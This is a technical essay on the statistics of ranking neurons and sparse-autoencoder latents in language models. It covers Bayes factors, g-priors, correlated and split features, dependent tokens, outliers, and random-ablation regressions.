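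The paper calls this "redundant voting". Neurons that can partly replace each other are probably often active on the same prompts, which would split the inclusion probability among them. But the experiment measured the effects of removing neurons, not the correlations between their activations, which a regression would use.

SAE latents have a different problem, feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from GPT-2 small in which at least ten latents share a single yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence. These latents fire on mostly separate groups of prompts, so they are not copies of one another.

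Splitting a concept across several latents can be worse for a regression than having copies. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 100 prompts and explains 20% of the variation in the output. With g = 100, a single latent that fires whenever the concept is present has a Bayes factor of 5,500. If ten latents instead split those 50 prompts, firing on five each, each latent has a Bayes factor of only about 0.17. A model with all ten would typically reach an R² of about 0.27, since the extra coefficients also fit some noise, but its Bayes factor would be about 0.0006 because of the penalty for model size. Adding the ten columns into one would restore the Bayes factor of 5,500 if the latents affect the output equally and the researcher knows which ones to add.

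Absorption puts zeros in a broad latent's column where the latent should be active. Training penalizes an SAE for using many latents at once. If the latent for the word "short" also carries the direction for "starts with S", the SAE can represent "short" with one latent instead of two, and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that word. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 35% in first-letter tests on Gemma-2-2B, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. If absorption turned off the single latent in the example above on ten of its 50 prompts, its Bayes factor would drop from 5,500 to 110.

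*Tree SAE* (2026) explains how researchers measure absorption and splitting. For absorption, they pick the latents that best detect a word's first letter and count the words on which those latents fail. For splitting, they check whether adding another latent noticeably improves detection. *C²R* (2026) reports that an ordinary SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B had an absorption rate of 20% and 1.12 latents per letter. An extra training penalty cut absorption to 6% without making the SAE less faithful to the model. Splitting looks mild on this test, but the test covers only spelling and doesn't count latents that improve detection very little.

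*C²R* also reports a composition score of 0.33 for the ordinary SAE. If this is the usual score that *Tree SAE* describes, it is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the most similar other latent's direction. In that case, most latents within one SAE are far from copying any other latent's direction. Their activations can still be highly correlated on a narrow family of prompts where a few concepts always appear together.

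### A different SAE, a different list

Two SAEs trained on the same data, differing only in random seed, learn partly different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Shi and colleagues report 94% agreement between two SAEs with just 3,072 latents each.

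In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data still left about 8% unstable. Using an older SAE design that penalizes total activation had a larger effect, leaving only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%.

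Unstable latents individually had little effect on the model's predictions, so they are less likely to reach the top of a ranking. As a group, they covered much the same directions in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each SAE divided those directions differently. A researcher who finds one in a ranking should therefore be wary of naming it. Pooling the latents from ten SAEs would not solve this, because about half of the latents would have a close match in nearly every SAE, which recreates the problem of ten copies.

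### Copies by coincidence

With few prompts, unrelated latents can also have identical columns. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average. Suppose a researcher records one token from each of 100 prompts, and all 8,550 or so stable latents in one of these SAEs fire independently at that rate. About 2,400 latents would fire on exactly one prompt, an average of 24 per prompt. Those that fire only on the same prompt have identical columns after rescaling, so no regression on those 100 prompts can distinguish them. Actual firing rates vary widely, so the number would differ, but some columns must match if more than 100 latents fire exactly once.

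Neurons that are active on every prompt are much less prone to this. Among 32,768 independent, normally distributed neurons, the highest correlation between any two on 100 prompts would be about 0.56. A correlation of 0.95 between two neurons on 100 prompts is almost certainly not a coincidence, although it may come from the choice of prompts.

### Ranking groups instead of features

The simplest remedy is to keep one member of each correlated group. *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026) describes a version from genetics, called clumping, that keeps the variable most strongly associated with the output and drops its correlated neighbors. This shortens the list but hides the uncertainty about which variable is the right one. In the example where the first neuron's share was 0.76, clumping would discard a neuron that had a 24% chance of being the right one.

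A better measure to report is the probability that the equation includes at least one member of the group. With a sampler, this is the share of recorded sets that contain any member. For the ten copies of J on 200 prompts, it is above 0.9999. The researcher can also count the group as one discovery when controlling the false discovery rate, whereas a single copy with an inclusion probability of 0.1 would never qualify.

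A large group can have a high probability before anyone sees the data. With no cap on set size, the size-uniform prior gives any group of ten features a probability of 10/11. The researcher should therefore report the prior probability too. Wang and colleagues also object that deciding which features to group, and how many groups to make, is arbitrary.

Their own method, the sum of single effects (SuSiE), finds the groups during the analysis. It writes the coefficients as a sum of L effects, each belonging to exactly one feature. If all features are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a given effect belongs to feature j is

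$$\alpha_j = \frac{\mathrm{BF}_j}{\sum_k \mathrm{BF}_k}$$

where BF_j is the Bayes factor of feature j alone. The program fits one effect at a time to whatever the current estimates of the others leave unexplained, and repeats until the results settle. For each effect, it then sorts the features by α and adds them to a list until their total reaches 95%. The list is a credible set, which should contain at least one relevant feature with 95% probability. In the four-feature example, SuSiE would report {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which is exactly what the inclusion probabilities failed to convey.

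SuSiE gives each effect a normal prior. With standardized columns and a prior variance of gσ²/n, this is the g-prior for a single feature, so the two methods are compatible. However, SuSiE only approximates the full posterior, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for problems with few detectable effects. It would not help with the ten split latents, because each would need its own effect.

Weak features are also a problem. On 100 prompts, J's Bayes factor is 5,500, but the Bayes factors of 32,767 noise features would typically add up to about 11,000. J's probability would then be about 1/3, and the 95% credible set would contain roughly 25,000 features. SuSiE would normally discard such a set. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) notes that the original program reports a set only if every pair of its features has a correlation above 50%.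 The paper also explains how another method, BLiP, can find many more signals from SuSiE's output.

### Priors for redundant features

Copies also raise a group's prior probability. On 100 prompts, J's odds relative to the empty set are 0.17 under the size-uniform prior, a probability of 0.14. With ten copies, the group's odds rise to 1.7 and its probability to 0.63, although the evidence is the same. The effect is far larger if every feature set has equal prior probability, because there are 1,023 ways to include at least one of ten copies and one way to leave them all out.

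With a fixed inclusion probability w, the model is more likely to include at least one of k copies than to exclude them all only if (1 − w)^k is below 1/2. Barbieri and colleagues say this holds for a group of copies under any fixed w, but with w = 5/32,768 it would take more than 4,500 copies.

Dilution priors correct the imbalance by giving the whole group the probability of one feature. If an ordinary feature has prior inclusion probability w, each of k copies gets

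$$w_{\text{copy}} = 1-(1-w)^{1/k}$$

which is close to w/k when w is small. Each copy then ranks even lower on its own, so this prior only makes sense alongside group inclusion probabilities. Barbieri and colleagues also acknowledge that it's much less clear what to do when features are correlated but not identical.

Other priors use groups that the researcher defines in advance. *R2 priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression* (Aguilar, Kohns and colleagues, 2025) puts a prior on R², divides the explained variation among groups, and then divides each group's share among its members. In the paper's simulations, this prior was competitive with other grouped priors and shrank real effects less than those that allow coefficients of exactly zero. But its own coefficients are never exactly zero, so it provides no inclusion probabilities. The paper lists several related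 priors from 2025 and 2026, some of which allow whole groups to be zero and so would suit a ranking better.

A new kind of SAE could supply the groups. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small SAE to each general latent, so that a latent for marriage has sublatents for topics such as divorce and engagement. A sublatent can fire only when its parent does, and at most one fires per parent at a time. The parent's column can therefore replace a group of split latents, which adds one coefficient to the regression instead of ten.

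## Which assumptions of the linear model do activations break?

A normal linear model can handle SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs, and neurons with skewed activations, as many have. The model takes the activation matrix X as given, so a column can contain only zeros and ones instead of normally distributed values. Its assumptions are about the errors, the part of the output that a feature set leaves unexplained. The errors should be independent across examples and normally distributed, with the same variance everywhere. They should also average zero whatever values the features take, which is what linearity means.

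A network usually adds no random noise, so the same prompt gives the same logit difference apart from rounding. The linear model's errors are therefore the combined effect of everything outside the feature set, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be independent or normal.

### Tokens from the same text

Suppose a neuron accounts for 5% of the variation in a logit difference over 100 prompts. With g = n = 100, its Bayes factor is about 1.2. If a researcher duplicates the rows so that each appears ten times, the copies add no information and R² stays at 0.05. But with g = n = 1,000, the Bayes factor is now about 4 billion.

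Recording every token of a text is a milder version of the same mistake. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that activations at the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activations. (Part of this is automatic, because 500 arbitrary directions would capture some of any activation.) They also found that the correlation between tokens depends on their position in the text.

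*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) examines individual SAE latents in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a latent fires, the model's activations stay aligned with its direction for some time. This alignment fades faster when the text strings together sentences from unrelated documents, so some of it comes from the wider context. Earlier latents also predict part of what the SAE fails to reconstruct at later tokens. In a regression on latents, that part goes into the errors, which are then correlated across tokens.

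Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. For n examples in groups of m, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 600 short stretches of brain recordings, 20 per person. With ρ = 0.6 they are worth about 48 independent ones. By the same formula, 200 prompts from ten templates would be worth about 16. If we put 16 in place of both n and g, neuron J's Bayes factor falls from 270 million to about 1.2.

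It is important to change n in both places. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) describes versions of BIC that put the effective sample size into the penalty for each coefficient. Those versions belong to models that already account for the grouping when they measure fit. Ordinary regression doesn't, so adjusting only the penalty makes things worse:

| How the ten copies are scored | n in the exponents | g | Bayes factor |
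|---|---|---|---|
| As 1,000 separate examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 billion |
| Smaller g only | 1,000 | 100 | 10 billion |
| Effective sample size throughout | 100 | 100 | 1.2 |

*Estimating Bayes factors from minimal summary statistics* (2019) uses the same effective sample size for experiments that measure each person several times. This size equals the number of people when each person's measurements are perfectly correlated. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives a similar warning for qualitative research, where several observations may come from one interview.

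Dependence does more harm to a ranking because it inflates some features' scores more than others. For a regression coefficient, ρ is the feature's within-group correlation multiplied by the errors' within-group correlation. Suppose we sample 20 tokens from each of ten texts, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a text. A latent for commas switches on and off throughout each text, so its correlation is near zero and its effective sample size stays near 200. A latent for the topic of the text might have a correlation of 0.8, which would reduce its effective sample size to about 23.

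If such a topic latent were unrelated to the output, it would still have a more than 40% chance of getting a Bayes factor above 1, compared with 2% for the comma latent. It would also have about a 3% chance of matching J's Bayes factor of 270 million. Luo and colleagues found that persistence varies widely between latents, so a ranking that treats tokens as separate examples will tend to push slow-changing, topic-like latents towards the top.

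*The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) reports simulations in which the right sample size was the number of groups for variables that differ only between groups, and the total number of observations for variables that differ within groups.

The safest remedy is to record one token per text, at the same position each time. For prompts from templates, the researcher can add a column for each template to every feature set, including the empty one. With 200 prompts and ten templates, 190 then replaces n − 1 = 199 in the formula. This removes any shift shared by all the prompts from a template, but the researcher can no longer score a feature that is constant within each template. Such a feature effectively has one example per template.

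### Latents that hardly ever fire

A latent that equals 1 on two of 200 prompts and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so with g = n the prior standard deviation of its coefficient is about 10σ. The prior is this wide because the g-prior scales coefficients so that each feature is expected to account for a similar share of the output's variation over all the prompts. A latent that fires on only two prompts could do that only by moving the output by a large amount on those two.

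Suppose a latent raises the output by one standard deviation of the errors whenever it fires. If it fires on half of the 200 prompts, it accounts for 20% of the variation and gets a Bayes factor of 270 million, like J. If it fires on only two, it accounts for 1% and gets a Bayes factor of about 0.19, which is evidence against it, even though its effect when active is the same. The Bayes factor measures how much a latent matters over this particular collection of prompts, so a researcher who cares about a rare latent has to write prompts that activate it.

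Rare latents can also score far too high. A latent that fires on a single prompt can fit that prompt perfectly, whatever its output. If one output lies five standard deviations from the others, every latent that fires only on that prompt gets a Bayes factor of about 8,600. By the earlier estimate for GPT-2, there may well be a couple of dozen such latents. An outlier of that size would turn up in about one in 9,000 sets of 200 prompts if the errors were normal, but in nearly half of them if the errors followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails.

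Splitting the data helps little. If a latent fires on two of 200 prompts and the researcher splits the prompts into random halves, both firings land in the same half about 50% of the time. The latent's column is then constant in the other half, and the program should drop it there without treating its absence as evidence against the latent.

Luo and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which about 20 are active on a token, so a latent fires on 0.12% of tokens on average. If every latent fired at that rate, only about 400 would fire at least twice in 200 independent tokens. At that rate, a latent would fire ten times, on average, in about 8,200 tokens.

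Researchers often avoid the problem by keeping only the most active latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studied sentiment in 4,096 film-review sentences and kept the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average activation. Even among those, the latent that ranked third fired on only 5.2% of the sentences, which is about 210 here but would be about ten in a set of 200. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the cut may have removed rare latents that matter. Requiring a minimum number of firings, say ten, would work better for a regression, because it removes latents that fire too rarely to assess and keeps those that fire weakly but often.

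### Outlier dimensions

Researchers sometimes use the coordinates of the residual stream as candidate features. In many transformers, a few of these coordinates take values far larger than the rest, often on particular tokens such as the first in the text. Their size alone doesn't affect the g-prior score, and it doesn't affect the ridge version's score if the columns are standardized.

Extreme values on a few prompts are more damaging. Suppose a coordinate behaves like J on 199 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, but jumps to 100 on the last one. That prompt accounts for 98% of the column's variation, so it almost determines the fitted line. If the output on that prompt is average, R² drops from 0.20 to 0.004 and the Bayes factor from 270 million to about 0.1. The assumption that fails is linearity, because a relationship that is linear between −3 and 3 doesn't continue to 100. The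 column's unusual distribution doesn't itself break any assumption.

A program can flag every column in which one prompt supplies more than, say, a fifth of the variation. Plotting the output against each feature would also reveal such prompts, but 32,768 plots are too many to inspect. The usual fixes are to leave out the first token and other special tokens, or to cap extreme values.

Rounding is a less obvious problem. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two or three significant digits. Near 2,000, the format can represent only multiples of 8. If a coordinate stays near 2,000 and its meaningful variation is smaller than 8, the recorded column may be constant, or its variation may be mostly rounding error.

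### Errors with heavy tails

Least squares gives large errors a lot of weight, which is ideal when the errors are normal but inefficient when they have heavy tails. *Tractable Bayesian variable selection* (Rossell and Rubio, 2016) calculates how inefficient by comparing the normal distribution with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, a normal model needs twice as many examples as a Laplace model to estimate the coefficients equally precisely, while if the errors are normal, the Laplace model needs 1.57 times as many as the normal model. Ignoring skewness also increases the number of examples needed, by a factor of about 1.5 when normal-looking errors spread three times as far on one side as on the other.

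Rossell and Rubio also show that assuming the wrong error distribution multiplies a useless feature's Bayes factor by a term that approaches a constant as data accumulate, while for a real feature that term grows or shrinks exponentially with n. In large samples, then, the main harm is that real features score too low. They add that false positives can still be a serious problem in samples of ordinary size, and the rare latents above are an example.

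One recommendation is to let the data choose among four error distributions: normal, Laplace, and a skewed version of each. When the errors look normal, the method uses the normal model. The other three have no closed-form marginal likelihood, so the researcher must approximate it for each feature set. This is fast enough for rescoring the leading sets but slow for a search through thousands of features.

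Heavy-tailed errors mostly lower the scores of real features together, because all features share the same errors. This changes the order among common features less than it changes the number that pass a threshold. The researcher can check for heavy tails with a histogram of the errors from the best few feature sets.

### Prompts on which nothing happens

Points that fit too well can be just as harmful as outliers. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the output depends weakly on four features. In about half of the examples, chosen by coin toss, every feature and the output are exactly zero. These "inliers" lie exactly on the correct regression line, but they cause standard Bayesian selection to choose models with far too many features.

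The method eventually recovered, but it needed many more examples with 100 candidate features than with 50. When the researchers removed the inliers' effect by giving all examples the same error variance, the method worked very well, and the extra candidates made no difference. The main experiments did not use g-priors on the coefficients, but the problem comes from the model of the errors, which is the same with a g-prior. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems.

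Suppose 100 of 200 prompts are inliers. They add nothing to the variation in the features or the output, so R² is the same as it would be on the 100 active prompts alone. But the Bayes factor formula uses n = 200, as if R² had come from twice as much evidence. With g = 200, the chance that a useless feature gets a Bayes factor above 1 rises from 2% to about 11%. Among 32,768 useless candidates, the expected number that reach even odds against the empty set under the size-uniform prior rises from 0.01 to about 11.

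A study of latents for legal language could produce this pattern if half the prompts contain no legal language and the output, such as a logit difference between two legal terms, barely varies across those prompts. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own example "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to show whether real data behave this way, and nobody appears to have checked this on network activations.

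Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, so that each example counts for less. A procedure called SafeBayes picks η by testing how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. In one run with 100 examples, about half of them inliers, it chose about 0.4, close to the 0.5 that would undo the double counting. SafeBayes did far better than the standard method when there were inliers and only slightly worse when there were none.

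In the same run, leaving out the inliers also worked very well. This solution is easier when a researcher can see that, on a group of prompts, all the candidates are inactive and the output is nearly constant.

### When no feature set is exactly right

Most proofs that variable selection finds the right features assume that the true model is a linear equation in some subset of those features. This is rarely true for a network, because many nonlinear steps lie between an internal feature and the output.

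Normalization layers break the assumption that a feature has the same effect on every prompt. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final activations by their overall size, r. A latent that adds a fixed vector to the activations therefore has twice the effect on a prompt where r is 1 as on one where r is 2. If each value of r occurs on half of the prompts, and the latent's values are centred and unrelated to r, the best single coefficient is the average of the two effects and captures 90% of the variation that the latent causes. The other 10% goes into the errors, which are largest where the latent is most active. An outlier dimension can make this worse, because a jump in that one coordinate raises r and weakens every other feature on that prompt. For features of the final layer, the researcher can restore linearity by dividing each row of X by that prompt's r.

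Saturation is harder to correct, and it can put the wrong feature on the list. Suppose latents A and B each fire on half of the prompts, independently of each other. The output rises by 1 if either fires, and by no more if both do. A third latent, C, fires exactly when A and B do, and the network makes no use of it for this output. Even so,

$$y = A + B - C$$

is a perfect description of the output. Now add errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On 100 prompts with g = 100, adding C to {A, B} multiplies the Bayes factor by about 5,300. The regression needs something to represent the curve, and C is the right shape. Nothing in the activations or outputs separates this from a case in which the network really uses C. Only an intervention on C could, which is a further reason to follow a ranking with ablation.

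With enough data, the regression will keep selecting such stand-ins. In *Scalable Model Selection with Mixtures of g-Priors in Large Data Settings*, Fontana and Sansó (2023) prove that when no candidate set is the true one, the Bayes factor eventually favors a larger feature set over a smaller one it contains, unless the extra features add nothing to the fit in the limit. This holds for most of the usual mixtures of g-priors. With a fixed list of candidate features, the posterior probability of the set that contains all of them approaches 1. They call this effect "model superinduction".

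They tested it by fitting a wavy curve with up to 100 simple bent lines. The table shows the average number of lines under Maruyama and George's prior and under a new prior that penalizes size more as n grows, with the prediction error of each:

| Examples | Lines, Maruyama and George | Lines, new prior | Error, Maruyama and George | Error, new prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 14 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
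| 10,000 | 36 | 35 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 100,000 | 42 | 42 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 68 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

As the number of examples grew from 10,000 to a million, the number of lines under the older prior nearly doubled, but the error fell by only 3%. The additional lines would have done almost nothing to help a researcher understand the curve.

Superinduction is not specific to the g-prior. Fontana and Sansó prove that an ideal method given the true model and optimized only for prediction would also choose the larger set, because the larger set predicts slightly better. Sometimes it predicts much better. On 664,911 satellite measurements of how much sunlight the ground reflects, their new prior used 265 terms instead of 1,156 and took 28 hours instead of 193. Its squared error was more than twice as large, though they describe its predictions as slightly worse.

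For a few hundred prompts, superinduction is still far away. With g = n, adding a feature that explains a share Δ of the remaining variation multiplies the Bayes factor by roughly

$$\frac{(1-\Delta)^{-n/2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 prompts, Δ has to be about 2.6% before the evidence favors the feature. A feature that explains 0.1% needs about 9,000 examples, or about 30,000 if the prior odds against it are 16,384 to one. A researcher who records outputs on ordinary text can collect that many examples in an afternoon. With that much data, many inclusion probabilities will be close to 1 and no longer useful for ranking, so it makes more sense to sort features by how much R² falls when each is removed.

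### The quasi-posterior

A method from 2026 tries to avoid assuming a full error distribution. Hadj-Amar and Jewson require the researcher to specify only the average of the output and its variance, given the features. For linear regression, their "quasi-posterior" turns out to be the ordinary normal calculation with the noise variance fixed at an estimate ψ̂. They use independent priors on the coefficients but say that a g-prior would work too. The Bayes factor is then the one given earlier for a known variance, with σ² replaced by

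$$\hat\psi = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{all}}}{n-p}$$

RSS_all is the squared error that remains after fitting all p candidates together, where p here includes the intercept.

Every feature set shares the same ψ̂, which raises the Bayes factor for adding the neuron with an R² of 0.04 on its own. Previously, that neuron was worth adding only alongside J. If ψ̂ is the variance left after fitting both neurons, the neuron's Bayes factor is about 1.3 with or without J, so a screen that scores neurons one at a time would no longer discard it.

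In Hadj-Amar and Jewson's simulations, the size of the improvement depended on the problem:

- With heavy-tailed errors, 20 coefficients and 25 to 150 examples, the quasi-posterior found up to 10 percentage points more of the real features than the normal model. The lasso found more still when examples were few, but its false discovery rate was above 40%.
- With inliers and 51 coefficients, it halved the normal model's false discovery rate from 250 examples upward, with no loss of power. With fewer examples, it made more false discoveries than the normal model.
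- On measurements of 56 genes in 192 people, both methods picked the same four genes as predictors of a fifth. On random subsamples of fewer than 150 people, the quasi-posterior recovered more of those four.

The method still relies on least squares, so its estimates are less precise than they could be when the tails are heavy. It does not help with dependent tokens or curved relationships, and it needs an accurate ψ̂. On 100 prompts, J's Bayes factor is about 21,000 if ψ̂ matches the variance that J leaves unexplained, 1.2 million if ψ̂ is 25% lower, and 1,800 if it is 25% higher.

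This sensitivity probably explains the poor results with inliers in small samples. Hadj-Amar and Jewson suspect that ψ̂ is imprecise there, but it is also systematically too low, because the inliers count towards n but add almost nothing to the residual sum of squares. The calculated average of ψ̂ is about three quarters of the right value with 250 examples and about half with 150.

The variance estimate fails when features outnumber examples. With 200 prompts and 32,768 latents, fitting all the candidates typically leaves no error, so RSS_all is 0, and n − p is negative. The formula then gives a variance of zero, which makes the evidence infinite for any feature set that explains anything. Hadj-Amar and Jewson also tried calculating the squared error from lasso coefficients, which reduced false discoveries in small samples but slightly reduced power. That change alone would not fix the estimate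 here, because dividing a positive error by a negative n − p gives a negative variance. They leave high-dimensional problems to future work.

A researcher could still use the method on a shortlist of features picked on separate prompts or without looking at the outputs. With 50 candidates and 200 prompts, about 150 degrees of freedom remain for estimating ψ̂. If the errors are independent and close to normal, the estimate would typically be within about 12% of the right value. It would be less accurate if the errors have heavy tails.

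## Does a highly ranked feature drive the output?

A neuron's Bayes factor against the model with no neurons measures how well it predicts the output alone, and its inclusion probability measures what it adds to the other candidates. Both come from recorded activations. A neuron drives the output if changing the neuron changes the output, and neither measure can establish this because neither involves changing anything inside the network.

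### An idle neuron that ranks first

Suppose a logit difference depends strongly on an attention head, a part of the network that copies information from one token to another. The researcher records only MLP neurons, so the head's contribution, h, is not in the activation matrix. Neuron A also affects the logit difference, but less. Neuron L responds to the same information as the head and has a correlation of 0.9 with h, but no later layer uses L for this answer. The output is

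$$y = h + 0.5a + \varepsilon$$

where a is neuron A's activation and all three terms on the right are independent, with h, a and ε each having variance 1. On 100 prompts with g = 100, typical results would be:

| Neuron | R² alone | Bayes factor alone | Bayes factor for adding it to the other neuron | Change in y if it rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.36 | 300 million | 10 billion | 0 |
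| A | 0.11 | 32 | 1,100 | 0.5 |

The idle neuron ranks first by a huge margin, and more prompts would widen its lead. Recording the head would solve the problem, because L adds nothing once h is in the equation. But researchers can rarely be sure they have recorded every cause.

Real networks contain units that are active but unimportant. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that lists the properties of animals. They compared each unit's activation on a task with how much the task depended on that unit, which they measured by switching units off in every possible combination. The correlation was 0.66, and many highly active units had little importance.

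### Tossing a coin for each feature

Random ablation deals with causes that nobody recorded:

1. Choose a prompt and toss a coin for each candidate feature.
2. On heads, leave the feature alone. On tails, switch it to a reference value, such as zero, its average, or its value on another prompt.
3. Run the rest of the network and record the output.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, then regress the outputs on the table of ones (on) and zeros (off).

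For an SAE latent, "off" can mean subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream, as Liu and Deng do.

The coin tosses are unrelated to the head's activity, so the head's effect can no longer be mistaken for an effect of L. They also let the experimenter control collinearity. Ten neurons with identical activations get ten independent columns of tosses, and with 200 ablations the correlation between two columns is typically only about 0.07.

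The experiment can also shorten the list of candidates. If 60 of an SAE's 32,768 latents are active on the token of interest and the reference value is zero, switching off the others changes nothing, which leaves 60 candidates, fewer than the 200 ablations. The results apply only to that token, so the researcher has to repeat the experiment on other prompts.

Switching a feature off does more than remove its contribution. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, note that ablation pushes a network's activations away from their usual values, and the regression measures the response to that disturbance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one such side effect. Ablating an attention head can shrink the final activations, and the normalization step then amplifies everything that remains.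 They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. On those tokens, the amplification occurred in 100% of cases when they set the head's output to zero, 99% when they used its average output and 91% when they used its output from other text. Setting a helpful head to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

### Errors without noise

Because a network usually adds no random noise, the errors in this regression come from its failure to be additive. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write the output for any set S of features left on as

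$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\,F(T)$$

where T runs over all subsets of the candidates and F(T) is the strength of the interaction among the features in T. If every on/off pattern is equally likely, the share of variation that an additive equation with all the features can explain is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_j F(\{j\})^2}{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2}$$

The rest comes from features whose effects depend on which other features are on. Running more ablations makes the estimated effects more precise but doesn't reduce this remainder. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for a similar regression on altered inputs.

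The on/off columns are scored with a g-prior, using the same formula as before. A feature whose switch accounts for 20% of the variation over 100 ablations gets a Bayes factor of 5,500, like neuron J. It is reasonable to treat departures from additivity as random error here because the experimenter draws each on/off pattern independently, although the errors may be far from normally distributed.

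The g-prior is easier to justify here than for recorded activations. With fair coin tosses, X'X is close to n/4 times the identity matrix, so the effects have nearly independent normal priors with standard deviation 2σ√(g/n). Features that are near copies of each other no longer get very wide priors that favor effects of opposite sign, and no column is almost entirely zeros.

An experimenter who can run many ablations should rank features by the size of their effects rather than by inclusion probability. With that many ablations, most inclusion probabilities could be close to 1, as happens with very large sets of recorded activations.

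### Two features that back each other up

Suppose the output is 1 if feature M or feature N is on, and 0 if both are off:

| M | N | Output | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1.25 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.25 |

Switching off M or N alone doesn't change the output, so a test that ablates one feature at a time would rank both last. Random ablation detects their effects because it sometimes switches both off. Switching M on raises the output by 1 when N is off and has no effect when N is on, so its average effect is 0.5, and so is N's. Each feature explains a third of the variation, and their interaction explains the remaining third. With 100 ablations split equally among the four on/off patterns and g = 100, the Bayes factor is about 40 million for each feature alone and about 10²¹ for the pair.

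However, the additive equation cannot show that the features are backups. If the output were 1 only when both were on, each feature would again have an average effect of 0.5 and explain a third of the variation. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs a third column that is 1 only when both features are on. Its coefficient is −1 for backups and +1 for features that need each other.

The share of features switched off also matters. Switching off half of them may leave a network that barely works, so an experimenter might switch off only 5%. But M and N would then both be off in only one ablation in 400. In 100 ablations, there is a 78% chance that they are never both off and the output never changes.

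Backup behavior also occurs in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another can compensate. Rushing and Nanda found the same for single heads on ordinary text, though the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. Three primary heads help the model choose "Mary", and eight others serve as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the logit difference between the two names:

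| Heads switched off | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Three primary heads | 2.29 |
| Eight backup heads | 2.27 |
| All eleven | 1.27 |

If we treat each group as a single switch, the average effect is 0.64 for the primary heads and 0.66 for the backups, more than twice their effects in the intact network. An additive equation would explain 87% of the variation across the four rows. Partial backup like this does limited harm to the regression if both groups are often off together.

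To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much each one's effect increases after they remove the primary heads. This method ranks a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so a researcher has to know part of the mechanism to find its backups.

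Attention heads can also interact with MLP sites. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports three cases in a 1.5-billion-parameter model where the joint effect of ablating a head and an MLP site differed noticeably from the sum of their separate effects.

### Regressions on random ablations

Shah and colleagues call their method component attribution via regression (COAR). They ablated random sets of components in image classifiers by setting their weights to zero, and recorded the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest incorrect one. They then fitted a separate linear regression for each image:

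| Network | Components | Share switched off | Ablations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

For the ResNet-50, the COAR regression's predictions for new random ablations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results. Adding up the effects of ablating one component at a time gave only 0.34. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to 42% of the variation, but part of the shortfall is estimation error, because there are only 4.4 ablations per component. Correcting for this with the standard least-squares formula raises the additive share to roughly 53%. Nearly half of the variation would then come from interactions between components, which COAR leaves out.

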